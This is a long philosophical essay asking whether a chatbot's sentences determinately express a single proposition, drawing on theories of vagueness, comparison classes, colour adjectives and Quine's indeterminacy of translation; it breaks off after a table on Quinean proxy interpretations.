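# Whether a language model's statement determinately expresses one proposition

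## What it means for a statement to express exactly one proposition

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and a chatbot is a language model adapted for conversation. People read a chatbot's sentences much as they read a person's, taking them to be about something and to be true or false. Philosophers of language call the thing that is true or false a proposition. Two people who agree about something believe the same proposition, and an English sentence and its French translation can express the same proposition. Whether a chatbot's sentence expresses exactly one proposition, and whether there is any fact about which one, is disputed. Much of the dispute depends on arguments that philosophers first made about human speech.

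*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes a babysitter, Sita, who says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall. Boys of his age average 102 to 109 cm (a figure that came from ChatGPT), so Sita's remark is true if she is comparing Malik with other five-year-old boys and false if she is comparing him with human beings in general. The group against which something counts as tall is its comparison class. Sita presumably has one in mind, but if a chatbot writes the same words, it is less clear what would supply one. A chatbot's statement "The scarf is blue" raises a similar problem if the scarf is turquoise, because its truth then depends on how far blue extends towards green.

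### Two models of a proposition

On one model, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. The proposition that the scarf is blue is the set of worlds in which it is blue, and someone who believes it holds that the actual world is in that set. On the other model, a proposition has parts, much as a sentence does. The proposition that the scarf is blue consists of an object, the scarf, and a property, being blue, joined in a certain way.

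The two models count propositions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) gives the standard example, "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers". On the usual view of mathematics, both are true in every possible world, so they express one proposition if propositions are sets of worlds, but two if propositions are structured, because only the second has prime numbers as part of its subject matter. The finer count seems right, since a child can believe the first without believing the second. Defenders of the first model have replies, for instance adding impossible worlds in which truths of arithmetic are false. The structured model has a different problem, which Bertrand Russell found in 1903. If propositions differ whenever their parts differ, then for every set of propositions there is a distinct proposition that all its members are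 true. There would then be at least as many propositions as sets of propositions, which is impossible because there are always more sets of things than things.

The choice between the two models matters little for the chatbot's sentences. "Malik is tall for a boy of five" and "Malik is tall for a human being" differ in truth-value in the actual world, so they express two propositions on either model. Showing that a statement is unsettled between candidates like these therefore shows it on both models. The choice matters when the candidates are true in exactly the same worlds and differ only in their parts, as with some of the rival translations that the American philosopher W. V. Quine devised.

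### The sentence, the occasion and the speaker

The question "What does it mean?" can be about a sentence's standing meaning or about what the sentence expresses on a particular occasion. The standing meaning stays the same from one use to the next, and anyone who knows the language knows it. "I am hungry" has one standing meaning in English, yet John uses it to say that John is hungry and Mary uses it to say that Mary is. Standing meaning is usually treated as a rule that takes in the circumstances of an utterance and gives back a proposition. For "Malik is quite tall", the rule would give roughly the proposition that Malik's height exceeds, by a fair margin, what is normal for a group that the circumstances supply.

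What a speaker means by uttering a sentence can also differ from what the sentence expresses on that occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Marga Reimer: a woman reaches for her keys on a shared desk, picks up her officemate's by mistake and says "These are mine". She meant her own keys, but her words were about the keys in her hand, so they were false. Similarly, Sita might say "Malik is quite tall" and mean that Malik needs new trousers, which is not part of what the sentence expresses.

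The standing meaning of a chatbot's sentence is the least troublesome of these, at least for anyone who grants that the chatbot is writing English. If the chatbot has no intentions, it means nothing by the sentence, and the dispute is over what the sentence expresses on that occasion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that, without intentions, it expresses nothing on that occasion.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

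An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more separate meanings. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, because the English words for the two happen to have the same form.

A context-sensitive expression has a single meaning, which yields different contents in different circumstances. "I" is the clearest example, since nobody thinks it has a separate meaning for each speaker. Philosophers disagree about how many other expressions are context-sensitive, though "tall" is a common candidate. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, points out that even philosophers who deny that "tall" is context-sensitive concede that people use it to communicate thoughts about many different standards of height.

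Vague words have borderline cases. A man with some hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and a turquoise scarf may be neither clearly blue nor clearly not blue. Schiffer (2017) remarks in *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning* that virtually every utterance is vague. Vagueness differs from lack of detail. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a man with three sisters in three cities announces that he will visit one of them. He doesn't say which, but what he said is perfectly clear. Similarly, "The scarf is blue" doesn't specify whether the scarf is navy or sky blue, but this alone gives no reason to think that the sentence expresses more than one proposition.

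A proposition is a candidate content of a statement if it fits everything that could fix what the statement says. A statement is indeterminate when it has several candidate contents and no fact makes one of them the right one. Blurred boundaries are one source of indeterminacy, but not the only one. Before Newton, people who called one thing heavier than another did not distinguish weight from mass, and their usage fitted the relations of having more weight and having more mass about equally well. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* concludes that their word "sort of stood for" each relation and determinately stood for neither.

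A question is underdetermined when someone's evidence doesn't settle it. MacFarlane mentions that he has only a rough idea of the current air pressure, although there is certainly a fact about what it is. Similarly, if Sita overhears a stranger say that a bat is stuck in the window, she may have no way to tell which sort of bat he meant, even though he meant one of them. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr compares the question of whether there is intelligent life on other planets in our galaxy with the question of whether a glass that is two-thirds full is pretty full. People hesitate over the first because they lack information, but they hesitate over the second even when they can see the glass and measure it. Dorr finds it natural to say that this second hesitation has nothing to do with ignorance.

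These labels can apply to one sentence together or separately. The word "bat" is always ambiguous, but when a speaker is thinking of the animal, nothing is left indeterminate. It is a mistake to conclude that there is no fact about what a chatbot's sentence expresses just because we cannot tell what it expresses. Our inability to tell is underdetermination, while the absence of a fact is indeterminacy, and inferring the second from the first requires an argument that no further evidence of any kind could settle the matter.

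### Four possible answers

When a chatbot writes "Malik is quite tall", we can ask how many propositions the sentence expresses. Rohrs (2017), in *Supervaluational propositional content*, asks the same about "Harry is bald" as a person might say it, and distinguishes four answers.

The first answer is that the statement expresses exactly one proposition. Someone can hold this view without knowing which proposition it is. Epistemicists, for example, hold that "tall" has a perfectly sharp boundary on each occasion of use, but that nobody can find it. One can also hold that the single proposition is itself vague.

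A statement might instead express several propositions at once. *Plurivaluationism, supersententialism and the problem of the many languages* (Sud 2018) defends a version of this view for vague language in general, on which vague language has many precise meanings. MacFarlane, who rejects the view, describes it as saying that a speaker puts forth a "cloud" of propositions. If the chatbot's cloud included both "tall for a boy of five" and "tall for a human being", its statement would have expressed both a truth and a falsehood.

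A third answer is that the statement expresses none. *Vague, So Untrue* (Braun and Sider 2007) argues that a sentence must have a unique meaning to be true or false, and that a vague word such as "red" has many equally good candidates for its meaning, so almost no English sentence is true or false. Braun and Sider also speak of a cloud of propositions around each vague sentence, and MacFarlane discusses them among supporters of the second answer. The two answers can therefore agree on the facts and differ over whether a sentence expresses the propositions in its cloud. As the case of "heavier" shows, the third answer seems to imply that nobody before Newton ever said anything true in calling one thing heavier than another. Braun and Sider accept such consequences and try to make them harmless by proposing a substitute for truth, which a sentence has when all its candidate meanings are true.

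The fourth and last answer is that there is no fact about which proposition the statement expresses. This is easily confused with the third answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the sentences "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. They argue that if a language model wrote this, without intentions, there would be no fact of the matter about what was literally said, which is the fourth answer. From this they conclude that the model would have asserted nothing and that its output would be meaningless, which is the third. Someone could accept the premise but reject the conclusion, on the ground that having two candidate propositions and no way to choose between them differs from having no content.

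### Two readings of "determinately one"

That resistance depends on a point of logic. Compare two claims about a sentence:

- Determinately, there is exactly one proposition that it expresses.
- There is exactly one proposition that it determinately expresses.

The two claims have nearly the same wording, with only "determinately" moved, but a simplified case shows that the first can hold without the second. In this case, the comparison class for "Malik is quite tall" is settled as boys of five, and only the boundary is open. Everything that could fix the boundary allows 112, 115 or 118 cm and excludes all other values. Each of the three is a precisification, a way of drawing a sharp boundary for a vague word that respects its clear cases. If the line is at 112 cm, the sentence expresses only the proposition that Malik is taller than 112 cm. If it is at 115 or 118 cm, the sentence again expresses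 one proposition, but a different one each time. So the sentence expresses exactly one proposition wherever the line falls, which makes the first claim true. The second claim is false because the sentence expresses each of the three propositions on only one precisification.

The same is true of necessity. In the final of a knockout tournament, it is necessary that exactly one of the two players wins, but neither player necessarily wins.

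The boy in the example is 130 cm tall, which is above all three cutoffs. The statement that he is quite tall is therefore true on every precisification, even though no fact settles which of the three propositions it expresses. So a statement can have a settled truth-value even when its content is indeterminate. The truth-value is in question only if the boy is around 116 cm tall, or if the comparison class is also left open.

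Keefe's *Supervaluationism, Indirect Speech Reports and Demonstratives* (2008) answers an objection from Stephen Schiffer about reports of what people say. Suppose Renata says "Harry is bald", and a friend reports that Renata said that Harry was bald. The report is plainly true. Schiffer objected that if "bald" has many precise candidate meanings, the report would require Renata to have said some precise thing about the number of Harry's hairs, or all such things, and she said none of them. Keefe replies that any way of making "bald" precise applies to both Renata's sentence and the friend's report, so the two always match. The report is therefore true on every way of making "bald" precise, even though there is no precise proposition of which it is true that Renata said it. If Keefe is right, "The chatbot wrote that the scarf is blue" can be a correct report even if no single boundary for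 "blue" belongs to the chatbot's sentence.

This defence has two limits. One is that it assumes every way of settling the open matters gives the sentence some proposition. If it were also unsettled whether a chatbot's sentence has any content, then on some ways of settling things it would express no proposition, and the first claim would fail along with the second. The other limit concerns what one counts as a proposition. Keefe contrasts indeterminately expressing many precise propositions with determinately expressing a single vague one. Someone who believes in vague propositions can say that "The scarf is blue" determinately expresses the vague proposition that the scarf is blue, so both claims are true of that sentence. This helps little with "Malik is quite tall" while its comparison class is open, because "tall for a boy of five" and "tall for a human being" give different propositions,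 however vague each is.

### What fixes the content, and how a model writes

A semantic theory states what the expressions of a language mean, and a metasemantic theory states what makes them have those meanings. David Lewis wrote that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies table manners. She can describe which acts a community considers rude at the table, and she can also ask what about its people makes these their manners rather than others. What "quite tall" means in English is a semantic question. Whether anything about a chatbot, its history or its surroundings gives its sentence one comparison class rather than another is a metasemantic question, and answering it takes some knowledge of how the sentence comes about. Most questions about indeterminacy are also metasemantic.

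Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how a language model represents words in context. The model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and converts each one into a vector, a long row of numbers. At the start, the vector for "tall" is the same wherever the word occurs. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds to every vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens in the text. After enough layers, the vector for "tall" differs between a conversation about a nursery school and one about basketball. If anything inside a model corresponds to a comparison class, these context-dependent vectors are the natural place to look for it.

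The model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every token on its list. After "To be or not to", it might give "be" the highest. The program selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. It can always select the most probable token, but chatbots commonly draw one at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. The same question may therefore get "The scarf is blue" on one run and "The scarf is navy" on the next. This randomness affects which sentence appears, but not whether that sentence expresses one proposition, just as tossing a coin to decide between two remarks does not make either remark indeterminate.

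The model's probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights so that it better predicts each next token in a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. The result continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further on examples of requests with suitable replies, and on people's rankings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer from this history that a model only predicts tokens and so cannot, for example, reason. This inference is mistaken because the objective that shaped a system is not a full account of what the system does, and because the later training had other objectives. Likewise, the training objective alone does not establish that nothing in a chatbot could select a comparison class for Malik.

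## Colour and degree words: how many propositions fit one sentence

"Tall" is a gradable adjective, which means that things can be tall to different degrees and that one boy can be taller than another. Linguists often explain such words with a scale. On an analysis that Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, traces to research on comparatives, "tall" relates a thing to a degree of height: x stands in this relation to d when x's height is at least d. In "Malik is 130 cm tall", the words "130 cm" supply the degree. In "Malik is taller than Tom", Tom's height supplies it. "Malik is tall" contains nothing that supplies one, so the standard analysis adds a threshold, θ, which depends on a comparison class, C:

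> x is tall if and only if height(x) ≥ θ(C)

The sentence is vague because of the threshold θ. "Kim is taller than Lee" isn't vague, and it is true if Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm. Kennedy observes that "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong in that case, because people don't use "tall" for such a small difference. Some gradable adjectives don't need an open threshold. Any bend is enough to make a line bent, so a line that is more bent than another is bent, whereas a boy who is taller than another may still be short.

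Kennedy gives a reason to doubt that θ is simply the average height in the class. People are reluctant to deny that a boy only slightly shorter than a tall boy is also tall. This reluctance produces the sorites paradox, in which a long series of tiny steps leads from a tall boy to a very short one who must supposedly be tall too. Nobody feels the same reluctance about averages, because one boy can obviously be just above average and another just below. Some linguists and philosophers have therefore proposed looser conditions, for example that a tall boy's height must "stand out" or be significantly greater than is typical.

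MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, replies that such conditions limit where the threshold can lie but don't fix it. Even if only one apple on a table stands out for its size, the threshold could lie at indefinitely many points between its size and that of the next largest. Similarly, *Vague gradable adjectives* suggests that the threshold for "The coffee in Rome is expensive" might lie anywhere from 2 to 4 euros.

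### Nine thresholds for one boy

Suppose Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, and the comparison class is boys his age. Suppose also that "tall" has nine admissible thresholds, from 110 cm to 118 cm in steps of 1 cm. (These figures are invented, and a finer scale would add thresholds without changing the argument.) "Malik is tall" then has nine candidate contents: that he is at least 110 cm tall, that he is at least 111 cm tall, and so on. Malik is taller than every threshold, so all nine are true, and the statement is true on every precisification.

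A boy of 113 cm reaches the thresholds at 110, 111, 112 and 113 cm and misses the other five, so only four of the nine candidate contents are true of him. Some candidates are true and others false of any boy who is at least 110 cm but less than 118 cm tall. All nine are false of shorter boys and true of boys who are 118 cm or taller.

Now let the class be all human beings, with admissible thresholds from 165 to 180 cm. Malik is at least 35 cm too short for any of them, so every candidate content is false. Any five-year-old boy who reaches 118 cm is tall for his age on all nine thresholds, but no boy of that age is anywhere near 165 cm. So if nothing settles whether the class is five-year-old boys or all human beings, the truth-value is unsettled for the very boys whom people would confidently call tall. An open threshold, by contrast, makes a difference only for boys about whom people would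 hesitate anyway. An open class does no harm when someone is tall relative to either class, as a man of two metres is tall both for a man and for a human being.

The words of a sentence may not select the comparison class, even when a noun follows the adjective. MacFarlane repeats an example of Kennedy's: "Kyle's car is an expensive BMW, though it's not expensive for a BMW." The noun after "expensive" is "BMW", but the speaker is calling the car expensive compared with cars in general.

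Choosing a class doesn't fix the threshold either. In another of MacFarlane's examples, eleven apples of different sizes are on a table. If someone asks for "the large one", a helper will hand over the largest, but if she asks for "the four large ones", the helper will hand over the largest four. Neither request misuses the word "large", though the apples are the same. Speakers have considerable freedom to put the threshold where it is useful, as long as their hearers can follow.

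### Blue scarves, red watermelons and painted leaves

"The scarf is blue" has the same kind of boundary problem. If a paint maker's chart has 100 numbered shades, from pure blue at 1 to pure green at 100, and the last blue shade could be any from 40 to 60, the sentence has 21 candidate contents. A scarf of shade 10 is blue on all of them, while a turquoise scarf of shade 50 is blue on only 11. Counting blue's borders with violet, black, white and grey would give many more candidates, but only the border with green affects whether the sentence is true of a turquoise scarf.

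Colour words also leave open which part of an object must have the colour. In *Indexical Predicates*, Rothschild and Segal describe a greengrocer who sells watermelons that are all green on the outside, some with red flesh and some with yellow. A customer asks for a red one, and the greengrocer points to a melon and says "It's red". An artist painting the same uncut melon in a still life says "It's not red". Both seem right, though the melon hasn't changed. A scarf that is blue on one side and white on the other raises a similar question.

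*Articulating gradability, dimension selection, and homogeneity in color adjectives* proposes building the choice of parts into the meaning of the word. On this account, "red" has a slot for a property that picks out the relevant parts of an object, and the word measures how red those parts would look to someone who saw them. If colour depends on how things would look, the lighting and the viewer matter as well. A scarf may look blue in daylight and greenish under a yellow lamp, and two people with normal eyesight may disagree about the same shade of turquoise. Defining the scarf's real colour as how it looks to a normal viewer in normal light excludes the lamp but still leaves more than one candidate, because daylight at noon differs from daylight at dusk and normal viewers differ from one another.

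The philosopher Charles Travis devised an example in which the truth of a sentence seems to depend on the speaker's situation, even though the leaves it describes look the same throughout. Pia has a Japanese maple with reddish-brown leaves, which she paints green. A friend who is decorating a stage set asks whether she has any green leaves, and Pia shows her the painted ones and says "These leaves are green". Travis judges her statement true. In a second version, the friend wants green leaves for a study of green-leaf chemistry. Pia says the same words about the same leaves, and Travis judges her statement false. He concludes that the sentence's grammar and the meanings of its words don't together determine whether it is true.

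Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz, in *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, tested these judgments on 431 people. Each participant read one version of the story and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that Pia's claim was true. The average rating was 3.63 for the stage set and 2.52 for the chemistry study. The friend's purpose affected the ratings, but both averages are fairly close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that many people don't share Travis's firm verdicts. An earlier set of experiments by Ziółkowski found the shift for the leaves but not for similar stories about walls, a kettle and apples, so the evidence is decent for painted leaves but much weaker for colour words in general.

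Some philosophers deny that what Pia says changes. Mark Sainsbury holds that her two utterances have the same truth-value, and semantic minimalists hold more generally that such sentences have the same truth conditions in every context. On their view, the two conversations differ only in what Pia conveys beyond the literal content of her words. Rothschild and Segal object that linguists test semantic theories against people's judgments about truth and falsity, so if those judgments are a poor guide to truth conditions, it is hard to see what evidence such theories could have.

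A milder version of the denial is that "red" literally applies to things that are red on most of their visible surface, and the greengrocer was speaking loosely. Rothschild and Segal treat this as an empirical hypothesis that may turn out to be right, but they know of no evidence for it.

Others accept that the content changes and try to identify which word changes it. Rothschild and Segal argue that "red" resembles "I" and "that", which apply to different things in different contexts. Kennedy and McNally (2010), in *Color, context, and compositionality*, argue that colour adjectives are ambiguous, with one meaning that comes in degrees and another that doesn't. Agustín Vicente instead attributes the change to the noun, since "leaves" can direct attention either to how the leaves look or to what they are by nature. To test Vicente's view, Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz gave some participants a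 version in which Pia says only "These are green". The difference between the stage set and the chemistry study remained, with averages of 3.78 and 2.36. But they note that participants may have supplied the missing noun mentally.

Which word is responsible makes little difference to the number of propositions. If the sentence changes its content between the two conversations, it could express at least two propositions, and something about the situation has to select one. Rothschild and Segal count the speaker's intentions as part of the situation, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that nothing else could select the proposition. Minimalists can say that Travis's sentence expresses one proposition in both conversations, but they still face the unsettled boundary between green and neighbouring colours. They also need an account of what a speaker communicates beyond the literal content, and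 that account is no easier to give for a chatbot.

### How many propositions, according to theories of vagueness

Van Rooij points out in *Vagueness and linguistics* that standard linguistic theory assumes each sentence has a precise meaning in each context of use, which vague sentences don't seem to have. Theories of vagueness try to resolve this conflict, and most start with the comparison class already fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry attributes vagueness primarily to fully specified phrases such as "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", which still have borderline cases. In the example here, the class is therefore five-year-old boys, with the nine thresholds above, and "He is tall" describes the boy who is 113 cm.

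Epistemicists hold that one threshold is the real one, so the remark expresses exactly one proposition. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, argues that nobody can find the threshold because knowledge requires a margin for error. On his view, nobody can know that the shortest tall boy is tall. A very slightly shorter boy would not be tall, so anyone who judged this one tall would be right only by luck, which isn't enough for knowledge.

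The obvious objection is that nothing seems able to make the threshold 114 cm rather than 115 cm. Williamson answers that the threshold depends on the way a large number of speakers use the word, and that this dependence is as unpredictable as the weather months ahead. MacFarlane also objects that a hearer can learn something from a remark only if speaker and hearer both know what it would take for the remark to be true. Speakers who didn't know the threshold would be like someone who says "This one is red" in front of a heap of coloured pills and, when asked which pill she means, can only say that it's one of the red ones. An epistemicist may reply that we can know which rule is in force without knowing its results, as we can understand "the mother of" without knowing who everybody's mother is. MacFarlane answers that speakers have no independent description of the threshold and can say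 only that it is whatever height counts as tall here.

Epistemicists are more convincing when they criticize rival views than when they defend their own, because most of those views also imply hidden boundaries. A theory that adds a middle category of boys who are neither truly tall nor truly not tall still implies a line between the last boy in that category and the first tall one, and nobody knows where that line is either.

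Another view is that the remark expresses one vague proposition. Logicians have tried to make this exact with degrees of truth, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true, so that "He is tall" might be true to degree 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties. The first is that, on the usual rule, a statement with "and" is only as true as its less true part, so when "He is tall" is half true, the contradiction "He is tall and it is not the case that he is tall" is also half true. The second is that each exact degree of truth needs its own boundary, which replaces one implausibly sharp line with infinitely many. MacFarlane adds that if speakers and hearers can't agree on a single threshold, they are even less likely to agree on a whole curve of degrees.

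A defender can say that the exact numbers are only a model, as a many-sided polygon is a model of a circle. One can also do without degrees and say that the remark expresses the vague proposition that the boy is tall. This avoids the difficulties with numbers but explains less, because it leaves out how the boy's height affects whether that proposition is true.

Supervaluationists hold that the remark expresses exactly one proposition on every precisification but doesn't determinately express any of them. They count a statement as true if it is true on all precisifications and false if it is false on all of them, so the remark about the boy of 113 cm is neither. Yet "Either he is tall or he isn't" is true, and "He is tall, but the boy of 114 cm isn't" is false, because no threshold would include the shorter boy and exclude the taller one. These are the right results, and they are harder to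 get with degrees of truth.

A drawback of supervaluationism is that some general statements are true without any example that makes them true. On every precisification of "tall", there is some whole number of centimetres at which five-year-old boys begin to count as tall. It is therefore true that there is such a number, although there is no particular number of which this is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it is honest to assert that there is a sharp threshold and then add that one doesn't really mean it. Supervaluationists can answer that "determinately" behaves like "necessarily" in the tournament example, where someone must win but neither player in particular has to.

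A more technical objection starts from the principle that "He is tall" is true if and only if he is tall. Supervaluationists accept that either he is tall or he isn't. By the principle, either "He is tall" is true or "He is not tall" is true, so the remark can't be neither true nor false. The best reply is to let "true" vary with the precisification too, and to call a sentence "determinately true" if it is true on every precisification. The principle then holds, and the remark about the boy is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

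Cognitive scientists often represent the threshold with a probability distribution. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a person of 180 cm has a 0.5 probability of reaching the threshold, and a person of 185 cm about 0.84. This approach explains particularly well how vague words can be informative. Suppose a hearer knows only that a five-year-old boy is 112, 115 or 120 cm tall, with each height equally likely. If the nine thresholds are also equally likely, a boy of 112 cm reaches three of them, one of 115 cm reaches six and one of 120 cm reaches all nine. On hearing "He is tall", the hearer should change her probabilities for the three heights from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. She has learned something about the boy's height, although neither she nor the speaker has picked a threshold.

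How many propositions this involves depends on what the probabilities mean. If they measure ignorance of a real threshold, the view is a form of epistemicism. MacFarlane objects that a related theory, by the linguist Chris Barker, treats speakers as uncertain about "the" threshold when there is no such thing. The probabilities can instead be weights on different ways of setting an open parameter, with no assumption that one setting is correct. Égré and Spector (2024) argue in *Explaining vague language* that vague expressions have such a parameter in their truth conditions. "Tall", for example, leaves open the value that "taller than 180 cm" fixes. If the probabilities are weights, the remark expresses no single sharp proposition, and the hearer doesn't need one.

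Égré and Spector also separate vague meaning from variable use. The economist Barton Lipman defined vagueness as a speaker's habit of describing the same thing sometimes with one word and sometimes with another. Égré and Spector object that someone might call squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half, although both words are precise and apply to squares. Likewise, a chatbot's words aren't vague merely because it calls one scarf blue on some runs and green on others.

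MacFarlane's own theory is a form of expressivism, the view that certain statements express plans or attitudes rather than beliefs about the facts. In his main example, a supervisor at an apple-sorting plant holds up an apple and tells a new worker that it is large. The worker can already see that the apple is 84 mm across, so he learns nothing about its size. Instead, he accepts a plan to count apples of 84 mm or more as large. The content of such a statement is a set of pairs, each of a possible world and a completely detailed plan for drawing such lines.

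Combining the boy's three possible heights (112, 115 and 120 cm) with nine thresholds gives 27 pairs. "He is tall" rules out the nine pairs in which his height falls short of the threshold, leaving 18. So the remark has one content of this broader kind, but it doesn't express a proposition in the usual sense, because its truth depends on a plan as well as on the facts.

MacFarlane says people can still call vague statements true or false on this view, since "It is true that he is tall" expresses the same plan as "He is tall". His theory also allows the supervisor to call an 84 mm apple large and then refuse to call an 83 mm one large. He accepts this, and explains our resistance to it by our practical interests. A college admissions office that fixed an exact cutoff score before reading the applications might find that it had admitted too many students, and people usually prefer to keep their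 boundaries flexible for similar reasons. A sharp line might be sensible in the apple plant, where the aim is to sort consistently. But MacFarlane's example assumes that everyone understands "large" as something like "large for an apple in this plant", so the plans settle only the threshold, and the comparison class has to be settled some other way.

Finally, a speaker might assert many propositions at once. On this view, someone who says "He is tall" of the boy of 113 cm says four true things and five false ones. One difficulty is that the candidates are nested. Anyone at least 118 cm tall is also at least 117 cm tall, and so on down. A speaker who asserted all nine would therefore be committed to the strictest, and "He is tall" would be just as demanding as "He is at least 118 cm tall". Defenders can say that putting forward many propositions doesn't commit a speaker to each one, but they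 must then explain which ones a hearer may rely on.

*Unarticulated comparison classes* (2010) arrives at many propositions in a different way, by adapting John Perry's idea that a single utterance has several kinds of content. The paper distinguishes indexical, referential and designational content. This plurality is less troubling because different kinds of content are not competing answers to where the threshold lies.

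Braun and Sider, who deny that vague sentences are strictly true, still allow us to assert one when all its candidate propositions are true. MacFarlane objects by imagining someone who says "Bonny went to the bank" without meaning either a river bank or a financial one, when Bonny in fact went to both. The sentence is true on both meanings, yet the speaker has surely failed to assert anything. Braun and Sider could reply that the candidate meanings of a vague word are much closer together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", which are neighbouring ways of understanding "tall", with the two unrelated meanings of "bat". I think this reply works for thresholds but is much less convincing for comparison classes as far apart as five-year-old boys and all human beings.

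### What no speaker settles

When Sita says that Malik is tall, she hasn't chosen between 114 and 115 cm as the threshold. If there is a real threshold, as epistemicists believe, she doesn't know where it is. If there isn't, nothing determines which of several precise contents her remark has. The same goes for anyone who calls a scarf blue. If a chatbot's statement had no content because nothing fixes its exact threshold, Sita's remark would have no content either. Braun and Sider accept something close to this for all vague speech, but on their view a chatbot is no worse off than a human speaker.

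Even the comparison class is rarely quite definite for a human speaker. Sita might be comparing Malik with boys of five, with children of five or with the other children at his nursery, and she needn't have thought about which. This is usually harmless, because a boy of 130 cm is likely to be tall for any of these groups. But she isn't comparing him with human beings in general. Similarly, the greengrocer's customer knows that the melon's flesh is what matters, even if neither of them could say exactly where red ends. If a chatbot's statements are indeterminate in some way that Sita's are not, it must be because nothing rules out more distant candidates, such as human beings in general.

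## Quine's argument from translation

Quine argued that, for every speaker, far stranger candidates than these remain open. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist translating the language of a people whom no outsider has met before. She has no dictionary, interpreter or related language to work from, so she can go only by what the speakers do and what happens around them. Quine called her task radical translation. He thought that if every possible observation of this kind would leave a question about meaning open, then the question had no answer.

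A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit". To test her guess, she has to ask "Gavagai?" on other occasions and tell the man's yes from his no. She can learn which is which by repeating his own remarks back to him, since his usual answer is probably "yes". If he says yes in front of rabbits and no in front of owls, her guess gains support.

Quine made this evidence precise by defining stimulus meaning. The stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is a pair of classes, the stimulations that would prompt him to assent to the sentence and those that would prompt him to dissent from it. A stimulation prompts assent if it would change his answer from no to yes. Stimulations are patterns of light on the eye, together with the input to the other senses. Quine used stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing dummy rabbit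 would prompt the same assent as a real one, and a real rabbit in poor light might not prompt assent.

The sentences "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" may have the same stimulus meaning even if the words apply to different things. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life. The man would therefore say "Gavagai" on the same occasions whether his word applied to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or rabbit stages. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, she would first have to translate the man's expression for "is the same as", which might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". In that case,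 he could answer yes even if "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts.

To translate words, the linguist has to divide what she hears into segments and pair them with English expressions. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. A complete set of them gives a manual that translates every sentence of the language, including sentences nobody has uttered yet. Quine claimed that two linguists could write manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, although each linguist would reject many of the other's translations.

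### What a word refers to

Quine drew two conclusions from this. One is the inscrutability of reference, the thesis that no fact settles what a word such as "gavagai" refers to. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, gives the argument two premises:

1. Only facts about how speakers use their language determine what its words refer to. For Quine, these are facts about what speakers are disposed to assent to and dissent from.
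2. All these facts together fit indefinitely many, radically different assignments of objects to words.

If both premises are true, the linguist isn't missing any evidence, because there is no correct assignment for her to find.

Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part" is poor support for the second premise, since the translator has to keep adjusting her translations of other words to make it fit. Gareth Evans used this problem in his argument from predication (1975), which concerns how words such as "white" combine with others. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, the white foot of a brown rabbit would be a white gavagai, and speakers should assent to "white gavagai" when they see it. If they don't, the translator can say that their word for "white" means "part of a white animal", but then she has to explain why they also use it of huts and clouds. It is much simpler to suppose that "gavagai"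 applies to whole rabbits. Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway defend Quine by arguing that some adjustment will always work, however odd.

Quine later preferred to use proxy functions, which need no such repairs. A proxy function assigns each object a proxy, which may be the object itself, and never assigns two objects the same proxy. Each name then refers to the proxy of its usual bearer, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the things it usually applies to.

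### Three boys and six interpretations

Suppose a small language has the names "Malik", "Tom" and "Omar" for three boys and the predicate "is tall", with its comparison class and threshold fixed. There are six ways to pair the names with the boys. For each pairing, the interpretation of "is tall" changes to match, so if "Malik" refers to Tom, "is tall" applies to Tom in exactly those possible worlds in which Malik is tall. There are eight kinds of world, depending on which of the boys are tall, and the table shows two of them.

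| "Malik", "Tom" and "Omar" refer to | "Is tall" applies to, if only Malik is tall | "Is tall" applies to, if only Tom and Omar are tall |
|---|---|---|
| Malik, Tom, Omar | Malik | Tom and Omar |
| Malik, Omar, Tom | Malik | Tom and Omar |
| Tom, Malik, Omar | Tom | Malik and Omar |
| Tom, Omar, Malik | Tom | Malik and Omar |
| Omar, Malik, Tom | Omar | Malik and Tom |
| Omar, Tom, Malik | Omar | Malik and Tom |

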